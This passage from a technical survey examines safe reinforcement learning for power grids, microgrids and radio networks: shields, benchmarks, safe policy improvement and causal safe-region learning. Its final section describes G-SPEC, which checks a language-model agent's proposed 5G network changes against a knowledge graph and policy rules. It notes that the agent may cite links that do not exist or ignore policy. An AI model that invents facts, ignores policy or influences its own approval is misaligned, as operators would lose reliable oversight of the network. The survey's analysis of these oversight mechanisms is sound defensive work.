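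Shielding also has drawbacks. An agent that never sees a dangerous state may learn less about its task. A post-shield can also interfere with learning, because the reward results from the action the shield executed, not the one the policy proposed. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action. The standard convergence proofs still apply if the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule and the learner can observe any memory the shield keeps, such as the overload counter.

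Alshiekh and colleagues compare two ways to train a policy when the shield overrules its proposed action. The trainer can penalize the proposal, which teaches the policy to avoid such actions but does not guarantee that it will. Or the trainer can give the proposal the reward earned by the replacement action, which does not discourage unsafe proposals because they never have consequences. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training. With the second, even a policy that has run safely for years could fail soon after someone switches the shield off.

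## Shields for transmission grids and microgrids

The backward computation that produced the battery's safe set needs a list of all states, which is infeasible to write for a transmission grid. Two shields from 2026 instead simulate what a proposed action would do over the next few minutes and replace the action if the predicted result is bad. One filters switching actions on a transmission grid, and the other runs the power supply of an isolated village. The first was built on the Grid2Op simulator, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing how Grid2Op defines success.

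### The simulator and the competitions

Grid2Op models decisions a human operator could make today, usually in five-minute steps, and omits most of the faster automatic control. Prepared time series set each customer's demand and each generator's planned output. The agent, the controller under test, observes generation, demand, line loading and switch positions. It can switch lines, move elements between busbars, redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar output, and use batteries. A separate solver then computes the power flows. The agent doesn't see future demand or unannounced outages, but it can simulate an action before taking it, as *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes.

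Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* make some actions illegal, such as changing too many substations at once. The environment replaces an illegal action with doing nothing. It also prevents a line from being switched again for some steps after each switch.

An episode ends early if a load or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. An overload alone does not end it, so "survival" in this literature means that the grid did not collapse, not that it stayed within limits. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, simple policies distilled from a trained one completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for a policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). The same experiments showed that a policy can earn a high reward despite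 temporary overloads.

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023, before the 2026 edition described earlier. The 2020 robustness track added an adversary that disconnects lines. The 2023 environment added alerts: at each step the agent can flag a line, which means that it predicts a collapse within a set time if the adversary cuts that line. A needless alert scores −1, correct silence +1, a collapse with a warning +2 and a collapse without one −10. If q is the probability of collapse after the attack, the expected scores are:

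alert: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

silence: (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q

Alerting scores better than not alerting only when q exceeds 1/7. So an agent that maximises this score would not raise an alert for a line whose loss brings down the grid one time in ten, whereas the N-1 criterion allows no such line.

According to Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, early entries put rules around the learned policy. They acted only when line loading passed a threshold, and some simulated the policy's highest-ranked proposals and executed the one that performed best. This is close to a one-step shield, although the entrants built it to raise their scores.

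### What recent agents achieve

Zetto and colleagues compared several generations of agents on a small test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. An episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Controller | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| DQN, an older learning algorithm | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO with redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO with switching | 40.3% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and added rules | 91.8% |
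| Tree search with a reward for survival only | 98.4% |

In the first row, a badly trained controller brought the grid down much sooner than no controller at all. The method in the last row is modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. Zetto and colleagues consider the benchmark effectively solved at 98.4%, but that result is less impressive as a safety record. The average episode loses 127 steps, so if failed episodes end halfway on average, about 3% of episodes fail. That means a blackout roughly every two and a half years, on the easiest grid in use and at the peak of training.

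*RL2Grid*, developed with transmission operators, covers larger grids. It standardises observations, rewards and action sets across seven base grids, with episodes of about a month. PPO's survival rate on the 14-bus grid was 99% once a simple rule kept it idle while all lines were below 95% loading. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no standard algorithm exceeded 29%, even with the smallest action set (50 actions, compared with 73,357 in the largest). These runs were limited to 48 hours of computing and used general-purpose algorithms, so they do not establish the best achievable result. The optimisation-based controller from the 2026 competition completed most of its one-week scenarios on a grid with 118 substations.

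The benchmark also includes one safety constraint that forbids load shedding and islanding (part of the grid separating from the rest) and another that caps total overloads. A Lagrangian version of PPO failed to satisfy them even on a 14-bus grid, and its overloads were worse than those of the unconstrained agents. Marzari and colleagues got a better trade-off between reward and violations on a six-substation grid by restarting some training episodes from states where the agent had acted unsafely.

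Much of the research still uses the small grid. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (September 2026) used it for all 55 training runs.

### A one-step veto on a transmission grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, proposes a shield for such agents. A learned high-level policy proposes an action, and a lower layer simulates it one step ahead in Grid2Op. If the highest predicted line loading exceeds 0.98, the shield vetoes the action and the system does nothing in that step:

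veto a if max ρ(next state under a) > 0.98

This is the rule in the preprint's appendix. The main text gives a limit of 1.0 and a different replacement, the safe action that changes as little as possible. It also mentions reconnection and redispatch as available actions, while the appendix lists only doing nothing and disconnecting a single line.

Malik trained the policies on the 14-bus grid and then tested them over 20 episodes with a forced line outage. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, a little under 17 hours.

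| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The plain policy lasted three times as long with the shield. But even with the shield active, the second row shows an average peak of 1.14, and the average survival of 158 steps means that some episodes ended in collapse. These results contradict Malik's description of safety as a runtime invariant that holds regardless of the quality of the policy, because an invariant would keep every line at or below its limit at every step.

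The three parallel lines from the N-1 example show how this can happen. An outage of one loads the other two, which have limits of 100 MW each, to 1.20 times their limits. The controller did not cause this overload, so no veto could have prevented it. If the policy then proposes a redispatch that moves 10 MW in total off the two lines, their loading would fall to 1.15. That is still above 0.98, so the shield vetoes the improvement and does nothing, which leaves the loading at 1.20. Nobody has checked that doing nothing is safe. The rule in the main text doesn't help either, because it searches for an action that meets the limit and there is none here.

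A better rule for an overloaded grid would pick the action with the lowest predicted peak. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a controller of this general kind as a benchmark on its smaller grids, simulating every candidate action one step ahead. The rule would still have the same weakness as the one-step check in the battery example. Malik lists the short lookahead as a limitation and gives delayed overloads as a reason to extend it.

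The results in the third row of the table are much better, but they are weak evidence about the shield. It vetoed only about one action every four episodes (0.25 per episode), so the good result comes mostly from the policy. Malik did not report how the hierarchical policy performs in the outage test without a shield. Twenty episodes without a collapse are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per episode, by the same calculation as the rule of three. When he moved the trained controller to a grid it was not trained on, it lasted 190.2 steps on average, so at least one of the 20 episodes there ended early even with the full system in place.

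The test on a large grid, again without retraining, does not separate the designs by survival:

| Controller on the large grid | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield with random actions | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical policy, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

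The plain policy survived every step without a shield, and the preprint gives no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.01 in peak loading is more than noise. The last two rows are the best evidence for the shield, since adding it lowered the peak from 0.98 to 0.87. The shield may have done this simply by keeping lines in service, as every veto would if the only alternative to doing nothing is to disconnect a line. A baseline that always does nothing would have tested this explanation, but the preprint doesn't include one.

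The preprint is also unfinished. It describes the large grid as having 118 buses in one place and 59 lines and 37 loads in another, counts that match the 36-substation grid in *RL2Grid*. It still contains an instruction to insert the figures. Its numbers are weaker evidence than those from a reviewed paper with released code.

### Shielded controller units for a village

Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026), in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, study a smaller system and guarantee more. Some of them work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility. Their microgrid uses a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators to power a village that has no connection to the main grid. Demand ranges from 180 to 540 kW and available wind power from 0 to 400 kW, both taken from a year of measurements at remote microgrids.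 The controller decides once a minute.

A single shield for all the rules of such a system is difficult to design and audit. The team therefore splits the rules by the devices they concern. Rules about the same group of devices go into one shielded controller unit, and two units may overlap only if one contains the other. The village has three levels of units: one unit for each generator, an orchestrator unit that contains both generators, and a microgrid unit at the top that contains the orchestrator, the battery and the turbine.

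| Unit | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|
| Wind turbine | None |
| Battery (672 kWh, 600 kW) | Charge between 10% and 90%, down to 5% in an emergency |
| Each generator | 3 minutes of warm-up at 100 kW and 5 of cool-down at zero; at least 30 minutes of running; otherwise 120 to 400 kW, or 440 kW in an emergency; a 48-hour average of at most 70% of 400 kW |
| Orchestrator | Generators start and stop in a fixed order and run at the same percentage of their capacity |
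| Microgrid | Generation equals demand in every step; wind comes before fuel; no command may make a later shortage unavoidable |

Every unit has a local shield and a digital twin, a simulator that uses sensor readings to match the state of the real system. A command goes first to the microgrid unit at the top, which corrects it if necessary and passes a part to each unit below. Each of those units then checks its part. Sensor readings travel back up and update the twins.

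The twins keep the local shields from working against each other. Suppose demand is 320 kW, there is no wind, and the learned controller orders the battery to supply 200 kW when it is at its lowest permitted charge. The battery's shield would cut the order to zero. If the microgrid unit had counted on the 200 kW, it would have requested only 120 kW from the generators, leaving the village 200 kW short. To prevent this, the microgrid unit first simulates how the units below it will respond. The simulation shows that the battery will deliver nothing, so the microgrid unit requests all 320 kW from the generators.

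Most of the local shields only clip a number to its permitted range or follow a short list of permitted transitions. The exception is the recovery shield in the microgrid unit, which runs simulations because a generator that has just received a stop command may be unavailable for eight minutes, five to cool down and three to warm up again. Before the shield accepts a command to start, stop or leave the generators as they are, it simulates the next nine minutes twice, assuming that it will order a start in every minute after the first. In one simulation, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical record, the battery discharges at its maximum rate, and the devices may use their emergency reserves. In the other, demand and wind stay constant and the devices may not use their reserves. If either simulation ends in a shortage, the shield moves the command one step towards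 safety, from "stop" to "no change" or from "no change" to "start".

For example, suppose that demand is 500 kW, there is no wind, both generators are running, and the learned controller proposes stopping the second. In the severe run, even if demand rises no further, the battery supplies 380 kW while the first generator idles at 120 kW. Over five minutes, this drains 380 × 5/60 ≈ 32 kWh from the battery, or about 33 kWh with losses, which is 5% of its capacity. A battery that starts below about 10% would reach its emergency floor of 5% before the second generator can supply power. The first generator can deliver at most 440 kW, which would leave the village 60 kW short, so the shield blocks the stop.

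This resembles the induction behind the safe set. Each accepted command leaves at least one known way to keep the supply going, which is to start the generators. The generators must also be large enough to meet demand. Two of them running at the 48-hour limit of 280 kW each give 560 kW, just above the highest recorded demand of 540 kW.

### What the microgrid experiment found

Because the rules are enforced elsewhere, the learned controller decides only whether to start or stop a generator and how much power the battery should give or take. Nekoei and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on 100,000 one-minute steps. The reward was the negative sum of fuel use and battery wear. They tested ten training runs on 100 days, the first ten of each month from February to November, and found no rule violations.

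The learned controller is compared mainly with a heuristic that utilities currently use. The heuristic keeps one generator running at all times, starts the second when the first has been above 90% of its available power for five minutes, and alternates between filling the battery with surplus wind power and emptying it. The learned controller used 24% less fuel than the heuristic, with similar battery wear. Part of the saving probably comes from stopping both generators when the wind is good, since a generator running at its minimum of 120 kW still burns 40 litres an hour (10 litres an hour plus 0.25 litres per kWh).

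Random commands under the same shield performed poorly, so the shield alone did not produce the saving, but it did help the learner. With a shortage penalty instead of the recovery shield, SAC used more fuel and still sometimes left the village short of power. A Lagrangian version avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded one. Penalising the learner each time the shield intervened made it overcautious, so it kept generators running longer than necessary.

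In this test, the Lagrangian controller was as free of shortages as the shielded one, so the test alone does not show that the shielded controller is safer. A hundred days without a shortage would be compatible with shortages on about 3% of days in the long run, and the ten training runs do not provide ten times the evidence, because they all used the same days. Unlike the Lagrangian controller, the shielded one comes with an argument for why shortages can't happen.

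Nekoei and colleagues state that this argument requires accurate digital twins and correct local shields. Their experiment could not test the twins' accuracy because it was a simulation in which each twin received the exact state of its device. They consider this realistic for batteries, generators and turbines, which have precise sensors, and suggest worst-case bounds where a twin is imperfect. The demand and wind data are real, but the training episodes started at random times in the same year that supplied the test days. If the historical extremes in the recovery shield also come from that year, no test day could have contained a faster change than the shield assumes, but a day from another year could.

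### What N-1 security would require

The two designs differ most in what they do after rejecting an action. Malik's shield substitutes an action that it has not checked, and his evidence for safety consists of averages over a few short episodes. The recovery shield accepts a command only if a simulation finds a way to recover afterward, which gives a conditional guarantee for any controller it is used with. Neither design covers the loss of a component as the N-1 criterion requires.

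On a transmission grid, a shield that limits only present loading can approve an action that removes N-1 security, the ability to withstand the loss of any single component. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 180 MW in total. Each is loaded to 0.6 of its limit, and losing one would raise the other two to 0.9, so the grid is secure. If the policy proposes to disconnect one line, the simulation predicts 0.9 on the other two, and a shield with a threshold of 0.98 approves. If either of those two then fails, the last line has to carry all 180 MW, nearly twice its limit.

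An N-1 shield would have to simulate each proposed action together with every possible outage. For a grid with 186 lines, that is up to 187 power-flow calculations per action, or almost 14 million for the largest action set in *RL2Grid*, so the shield could check only a shortlist. It would apply the same check to doing nothing. Because there may be no single action that restores security after an outage, it would also need a verified sequence of actions to fall back on, as the recovery shield has for the village. *RL2Grid* notes that present simulators do not treat outages exhaustively, rely on synthetic data, and model grids that are too small, since real ones can have thousands of buses. The Grid2Op developers warn that nobody has tested their software in production.

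Splitting the rules by device would help less on a transmission grid than in the village. Ramp limits and battery charge are local, but the flow on a line depends on every generator and switch in the network. The nesting rule would therefore assign each line's limit to the top unit, which would again have to handle almost the whole problem. The twins add to the difficulty, because each unit contains copies of the units below it, and the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of levels. With three levels, a step takes less than 0.05 seconds. Jin lists scaling to large power systems as an open challenge for safe reinforcement learning in general.

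For the village, the equivalent of N-1 is the sudden failure of a generator, the battery or the turbine, and none of the rules requires the supply to survive a generator or battery failure. This matters when judging the fuel saving, because a generator that always runs uses fuel but is also available if the battery fails. Covering a generator failure might take little more than a third simulation in the recovery shield. If the only running generator fails at a demand of 400 kW with no wind, the battery has to supply 300 kW for three minutes while the other generator warms up, which takes about 16 kWh, or 2.4% of its capacity. The fixed starting order would also have to change, because it forbids starting the second generator while the first is off, even if the first has broken down.

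## Safe learning for antennas, slices and cells

A shield for a power grid can predict the effects of an action because the power-flow equations determine the flow on every line from generation, demand and switch positions. Radio networks have no equivalent equations. Signal strength at a given spot depends on buildings, trees and passing lorries, and the load on a cell depends on what people are doing with their phones. Lu and colleagues see reinforcement learning as advantageous because it needs no complete analytical model of channels, traffic and movement. But a shield does need a model, so the lack of one is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee.

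Engineers describe radio coverage with probabilities instead. Suppose a propagation formula predicts a signal of −100 dBm at the edge of a cell, and phones need at least −110 dBm. (On this logarithmic scale, 10 units are a factor of ten in power.) Obstacles scatter the real signal around the prediction, and a standard deviation of 8 decibels is typical in cities. The share of spots at the edge with too little signal is then

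Φ(−10/8) ≈ 0.11

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one spot in nine lacks coverage, although the prediction has a tenfold margin. Cutting the share to 1% takes a margin of 18.6 decibels, and no margin cuts it to zero. Guarantees for radio networks are therefore mostly statistical. They hold with a stated probability, and they depend on measurements.

### Antenna tilt: no worse than before

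Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues wrote in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that reinforcement learning for antenna tilt had been kept out of live networks by the risk that a badly chosen tilt would cause coverage gaps and interference. For safety, the team, from KTH in Stockholm and the equipment maker Ericsson, required only that the learned policy perform no worse than the baseline policy it replaces.

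Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping learns only from a log recorded while the baseline policy was running. Each entry contains a cell's tilt, coverage, capacity and signal quality, the action (tilt up, tilt down or no change), the reward and the next state. The learner counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

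Suppose in some state the baseline makes no change with probability 0.7, tilts down with probability 0.2 and tilts up with probability 0.1. The log contains 70, 20 and 10 examples of these actions, respectively. With a threshold of 15, the log has too few examples of tilting up, so the new policy keeps the probability of tilting up at 0.1, even if those ten examples went very well. It gives the remaining 0.9 to the better of the other two actions. A very high threshold reproduces the baseline, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

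Vannella and colleagues tested this in a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users. The baselines were a set of rules already used in real networks and a half-trained DQN. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained DQN | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| Learned from the DQN's log | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
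| Rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| Learned from the rules' log | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

(The paper omits the minus sign from the worst-cell value in the fourth row, apparently by mistake.) The policy learned from the rules closed 87% of the gap between the rules and the best policy found. The policy learned from the DQN also beat its baseline, but its average was still worse than that of the plain rules. This kind of guarantee is only relative to the baseline, so if the baseline leaves a street without coverage, the new policy may too.

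The paper has no proof for this setting, only experiments, and their results varied strongly with the threshold, especially for the worst cell. Because the states are continuous, no state recurs exactly, so the method needs an approximate count that gives nearby examples more weight. The printed formula instead adds up distances, which would give the highest counts to states far from all the data. This may be a misprint, but software that followed it would rely on its estimates most where it had the least evidence. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020) continued this line of work two months later.

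### Antenna tilt: a shield built from data

Operators usually define safety by which states must not occur, and a reward above a baseline does not express that. Nikou and Orlić made this point in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021), which presents a shield from Ericsson's research department. A longer account, *Safe RAN control* by Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), defines safety as fixed bounds on the network's performance indicators. The shield works in six steps:

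1. An engineer chooses a requirement in linear temporal logic, such as G(coverage is good ∧ quality is good).
2. The software translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads endless sequences of states and accepts those that satisfy the formula.
3. A reinforcement learner practises in a simulated network, and the software records every state, action, reward and next state.
4. From these records the software builds a model. It sorts each indicator into a few ranges and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one combination of ranges to another.
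5. A model checker combines the model with the automaton and searches for sequences that violate the requirement.
6. If no safe sequence exists from any state, the engineer has to relax the requirement. Otherwise the shield blocks the actions that lead to violations.

Most of this is ordinary shield synthesis, but building the model from data is new. Alshiekh and colleagues assumed it was supplied. To keep the model small, the software includes only the indicators that the requirement mentions. If each indicator is divided into ten ranges, a model with tilt, coverage, capacity and quality has 10,000 states, while one with only coverage and quality has 100. Ericsson also demonstrated a user interface that lets an engineer compare the learner's actions with and without the shield.

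In simulation, the shield reduced the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639 and raised the reward by 68%. With a correct model and a safe starting state, it would have reduced the number to zero. Nikou and Orlić don't explain the remaining 639, but the design suggests some causes. Each cell's controller acts independently, so a change in one cell's tilt can spoil a neighbour's signal quality. The learned model can also miss transitions. If the learner tilted down 50 times in some state and never lost coverage, the model would contain no transition from that state to lost coverage, but the true probability could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

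Researchers have since looked for better data and methods that need less of it. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) trains a tilt controller on both real measurements, which take time to collect, and data from a digital twin, which may contain transmission and synchronisation errors. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) reviews tilt methods from simple gradient rules to Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning settings with few trials. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents a safe version of Bayesian optimisation and criticises learned tilt controllers for needing large amounts of simulated data and lacking safety guarantees.

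Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from settings known to be safe and uses measurements to extend them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, predicts the result of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. Suppose coverage must be at least 95%, and the optimiser may try an antenna tilt only if the value two standard deviations below the prediction meets that limit. At 7 degrees the model predicts 97% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the lower value is 96% and the optimiser may try this tilt. At 8 degrees it predicts 96% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the lower value is 94% and the tilt is not yet allowed. If the measurement at 7 degrees reduces the standard deviation at 8 degrees to 0.4 points and leaves the prediction at 96%, the lower value rises to 95.2% and the optimiser may try 8 degrees. This method assumes that coverage changes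 smoothly with tilt, but a tall building at certain distances from the antenna could make it change abruptly.

### Slicing: correcting each allocation

A slice with too few resource blocks delays its data, so the safety requirement is a latency limit for each slice. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) describes a controller that divides the blocks among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. The paper sets limits on both the long-run average latency and the latency in every 100-millisecond allocation period.

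The policy observes each slice's share of the traffic in the previous period and proposes an allocation. Its reward favours low resource use and falls as latency approaches the limit, which addresses the long-run average. A safety layer handles the limit in each period. It contains a predictor made of decision trees, which estimates each slice's latency from the traffic shares, the proposed allocation and the latency in the previous period. If a prediction exceeds its limit, the layer replaces the proposed allocation *a* with the solution *a′* of

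minimise ½‖a′ − a‖²

subject to Ĉᵢ(κ, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i, and a′₁ + a′₂ + a′₃ ≤ B

Here κ stands for the traffic shares, Ĉᵢ for the predicted latency of slice i, ωᵢ for its limit and B for the number of blocks. This operation is called a projection because it moves the proposal to the nearest point in the permitted set. Nagib and colleagues want the nearest point so that the correction preserves most of the policy's efficiency.

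Suppose the policy divides 100 blocks into 30 for video, 20 for voice and 50 for gaming, and the predicted latency for gaming is 13 milliseconds against a limit of 10. The predictor estimates that gaming needs at least 56 blocks, video 22 and voice 18. Taking the six extra blocks equally from video and voice would be the smallest change, but it would leave voice with only 17. The projection therefore takes four from video and two from voice, which gives 26 for video, 18 for voice and 56 for gaming. SafeSlice computes the projection by listing the allocations with acceptable predictions and choosing the one closest to the policy's.

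If gaming needed 62 blocks, the three minimums would add up to 102 and no permitted allocation would exist. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do in this case, although such a rule matters most when a network is overloaded. An operator would have to add a priority rule, for example that slices for emergency services receive their blocks first.

Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice in simulation with recorded traffic from virtual-reality games. They varied the traffic and, in some tests, lowered the gaming limit from 10 to 5 milliseconds after training. Compared with the other learners, SafeSlice reduced violations by up to 93.24%, long-run latency by up to 83.23% and resource use by up to 22.13%. A learner with the same reward but no safety layer used the fewest blocks and broke the long-run limit in every type of test. A Lagrangian learner did well only in conditions that resembled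 its training. These percentages are best cases, and even a 93.24% reduction would leave about 68 of every 1,000 violations.

The remaining violations probably have much to do with the predictor, which has a typical error of 4.42 milliseconds. Projection increases the effect of this error, because the nearest permitted allocation tends to lie right at the limit. If the errors are symmetric, an allocation with a predicted latency just under 10 milliseconds will exceed 10 about half the time. With normally distributed errors, a 95% chance of staying below the limit would require a prediction of at most

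10 − 1.645 × 4.42 ≈ 2.7 milliseconds

The same formula gives a negative number for the 5-millisecond limit. The error figure covers latencies of up to 50 milliseconds, and the error may be smaller near the limits. Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect predictor would have performed much the same, though they omit the figure. But they found more violations after lowering the limit, and they suspect that the predictor's error was the cause.

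Two further weaknesses come from what the system measures. The predictor receives each slice's share of the traffic but not the total, so if all three slices doubled their demand, only the previous period's latency would show it. The latency is also averaged over a slice's users, so it can meet the limit while one user's latency is far above it.

### Learning a safe region by intervention

A predictor trained on past records can also mistake correlation for cause. In a cloud RAN, which runs base station functions as software on shared servers, the operator decides how many processor cores each function gets. Suppose a delay requirement is met with these probabilities:

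| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Two cores | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Two cores are better at either load. But suppose that each load occurs half the time, and that the operator has assigned one core in 90% of low-load periods and two cores in 90% of high-load periods. The requirement then holds in 90.5% of recorded periods with one core and only 81.9% of those with two. An engineer who ignored load and required at least 85% would choose one core, the worse setting.

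The correct question is what happens if the operator sets the number of cores to *c* regardless of load. Statisticians write this as do(c), and here the answer is

P(met | do(c)) = Σ P(met | c, w) · P(w)

where the sum runs over the loads w. It gives 72.5% for one core and 89.5% for two.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, build a method on this idea. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the equations governing a RAN are known, but argue that its engineers do know which quantities influence which. They record this knowledge in a causal graph, which in their test network has 220 variables and 367 connections. The method looks for the safe region, the settings u that meet a specification with at least a required probability δ:

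P(specification met | do(u)) ≥ δ

In the first phase, the method uses the graph and existing records to compute the effects of as many settings as possible without changing anything. In the second, it tries new settings and updates a Gaussian process after each trial. It chooses only settings whose estimated probability, minus a margin for uncertainty, is at least δ. Among these, it prefers those expected to give the most information relative to their cost.

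Hammar and colleagues prove that the estimated region lies within the true one with a chosen probability α. The proof requires independent samples and smoothness conditions, and the estimates converge to the true probabilities only if the network's behaviour stays the same. In their experiments on a test network, δ was 0.8 and α was 0.7. A setting could therefore count as safe and still miss the specification 20% of the time. There could also be a 30% chance that the region contained settings that miss it more often. These values are acceptable for a demonstration, but far too low for emergency calls.

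The test network had four base stations running real 5G software, but the radio links between them and the phones were simulated in software, so no buildings or moving vehicles disturbed the signal. Before the experiments, the team recorded the network for 168 hours.

In one experiment, the method had to find processor allocations that kept throughput above 5 Mbit/s in both directions and power below 95 watts for about five minutes. The records covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores of a permitted range of 0.3 to 3, so the causal knowledge made little difference, and the method tried several unsafe settings before it had learned the region well. In the other experiment, the method adjusted the load difference at which a busy cell hands a phone to its neighbour. The records covered the whole range, and the method was about ten times as efficient as a version without the causal knowledge.

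In a separate simulation, the method converged after about six unsafe trials, while two standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms needed more than 60,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those algorithms were designed to find the best policy, not to map the safe region. An operator can then use the map to restrict a learned controller to settings inside the safe region. Hammar and colleagues suggest that operators could also run the trials on a digital twin, where an unsafe setting harms nobody.

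### Switching cells off to save energy

A cell uses power even when few people need it. In *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Energy-Efficient Base Station Cell Switching* (2023), a base station used 2,141 watts on average with every cell on. A simple rule, which switched a cell off below 20% load and on again when the others exceeded 80%, reduced this to 1,967 watts. A controller based on adaptive dynamic programming, a relative of reinforcement learning, reduced it to 1,906 watts. The simple rule therefore achieved most of the saving without learning. The learned controller's service quality score averaged 99.5 and ranged from 98.0 to 100.

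The main danger is a coverage hole. *Energy Optimization in Ultra-Dense Radio Access Networks via Traffic-Aware Cell Switching* (2020) warns that switching off small cells often creates holes in a conventional network, and describes an alternative in which a large cell stays on and covers the whole area. For most people a hole interrupts a video, but it can also block a call for an ambulance unless another operator's network covers the spot. A phone that can't reach any cell sends no measurements, so the operator's statistics may look good despite the hole.

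The safety requirement should therefore apply to every place and every user, not only to averages. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities over all states of a model. The paper's model has nine users in fixed positions and three cells that can each serve five users. Users are active for 100 time units on average and inactive for 10. A cell goes on standby when it serves nobody, and an arriving user can wake it.

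PRISM computed an average power use of 2.27, where each active cell uses 1 and a cell on standby uses 0.01. This is 24% less than if all three cells stayed on. PRISM also computed, for each user, the lowest probability over all states that the user gets a connection within a given time when active but unconnected. This probability reached 0.97 after 4 time units for seven of the nine users, but was only about 0.5 after 20 for the other two.

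Those two users are in range of a single cell, which covers six users but can serve only five. If the cell is full, a sixth user has to wait until one of the five becomes inactive, which happens at a combined rate of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 per time unit. The chance that this happens within 20 time units is

1 − e^(−0.05 × 20) ≈ 0.63

Connection delays and competition for the free place lower the figure further. When Metere and colleagues raised each cell's capacity to six, availability improved because the excluded users connected quickly. The extra capacity also allowed more energy saving, because one of the three cells could stay on standby almost all the time.

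The model leaves out much of the emergency-call risk. It assumes that every user in a cell's range has a good signal, that nobody moves, that no other application changes the antennas, and that any phone can wake a sleeping cell. A real phone in a coverage hole can do that only if the sleeping cell keeps listening or another cell can relay the request. The analysis applies to a hand-written switching rule that uses learning only to predict when users become active, and proving something about a trained neural network requires other methods.

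The number of possible states is also a problem. Each user is active or inactive and connected to one of three cells or none, so nine users allow up to 8⁹ (about 134 million) combinations before the model's rules exclude most of them. For larger networks, Metere and colleagues suggest statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs instead of examining every state. This scales better but, like other testing, can only put an upper bound on the rate of rare failures.

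### Checking a language model's proposals

The operator of a mobile network knows which nodes exist, which links connect them and which policies apply, so software can check a proposed change against this knowledge exactly. Vijay and Ethiraj (2025), in *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, use such checks to control a language-model agent that proposes repairs and other changes to a 5G network, because such an agent can refer to a link that doesn't exist or ignore a company policy.

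G-SPEC checks each proposal against a knowledge graph, a database of the network's components and their connections. It also checks the proposal against rules written in SHACL, a standard language for testing whether graph data satisfies given constraints (*TIO-SHACL*, 2026). If the agent proposes moving traffic from a failed node to another, the graph can show whether the second node exists and has the necessary links. A rule could also require two separate paths for emergency traffic, and software would then reject a proposal that left only one.

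Vijay and Ethiraj report no safety violations in a simulated 5G core network with 450 nodes. Repairs succeeded in 94.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for their baseline. They attribute 68% of the safety gain to the simplest check, which uses the graph to test whether the agent's picture of the network is correct, and 24% to the SHACL rules. The checks add 142 milliseconds, which is too slow for the fastest xApps but acceptable in the management layer above the RICs, where they intend the system to run. This delay grows roughly as k^1.2, where *k* is the size of the part of the graph being checked, so doubling *k* multiplies the delay by about 2.3.

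These checks are exact only for what the graph and rules contain. If the graph is out of date, the software may approve a path through a node that has failed. If no rule mentions load, a valid proposal can still overload its target, and predicting that load brings back the uncertainty about traffic. The agent must also have no control over the approval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in network control, lists the component in each system that decides whether a proposal is feasible. In some systems, trusted network functions or fixed templates enforce the constraints. In another, software tools test facts about the network but a language model makes the final decision, which can be wrong even when every tool is right.

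## Voltage and frequency controllers that are stable by design

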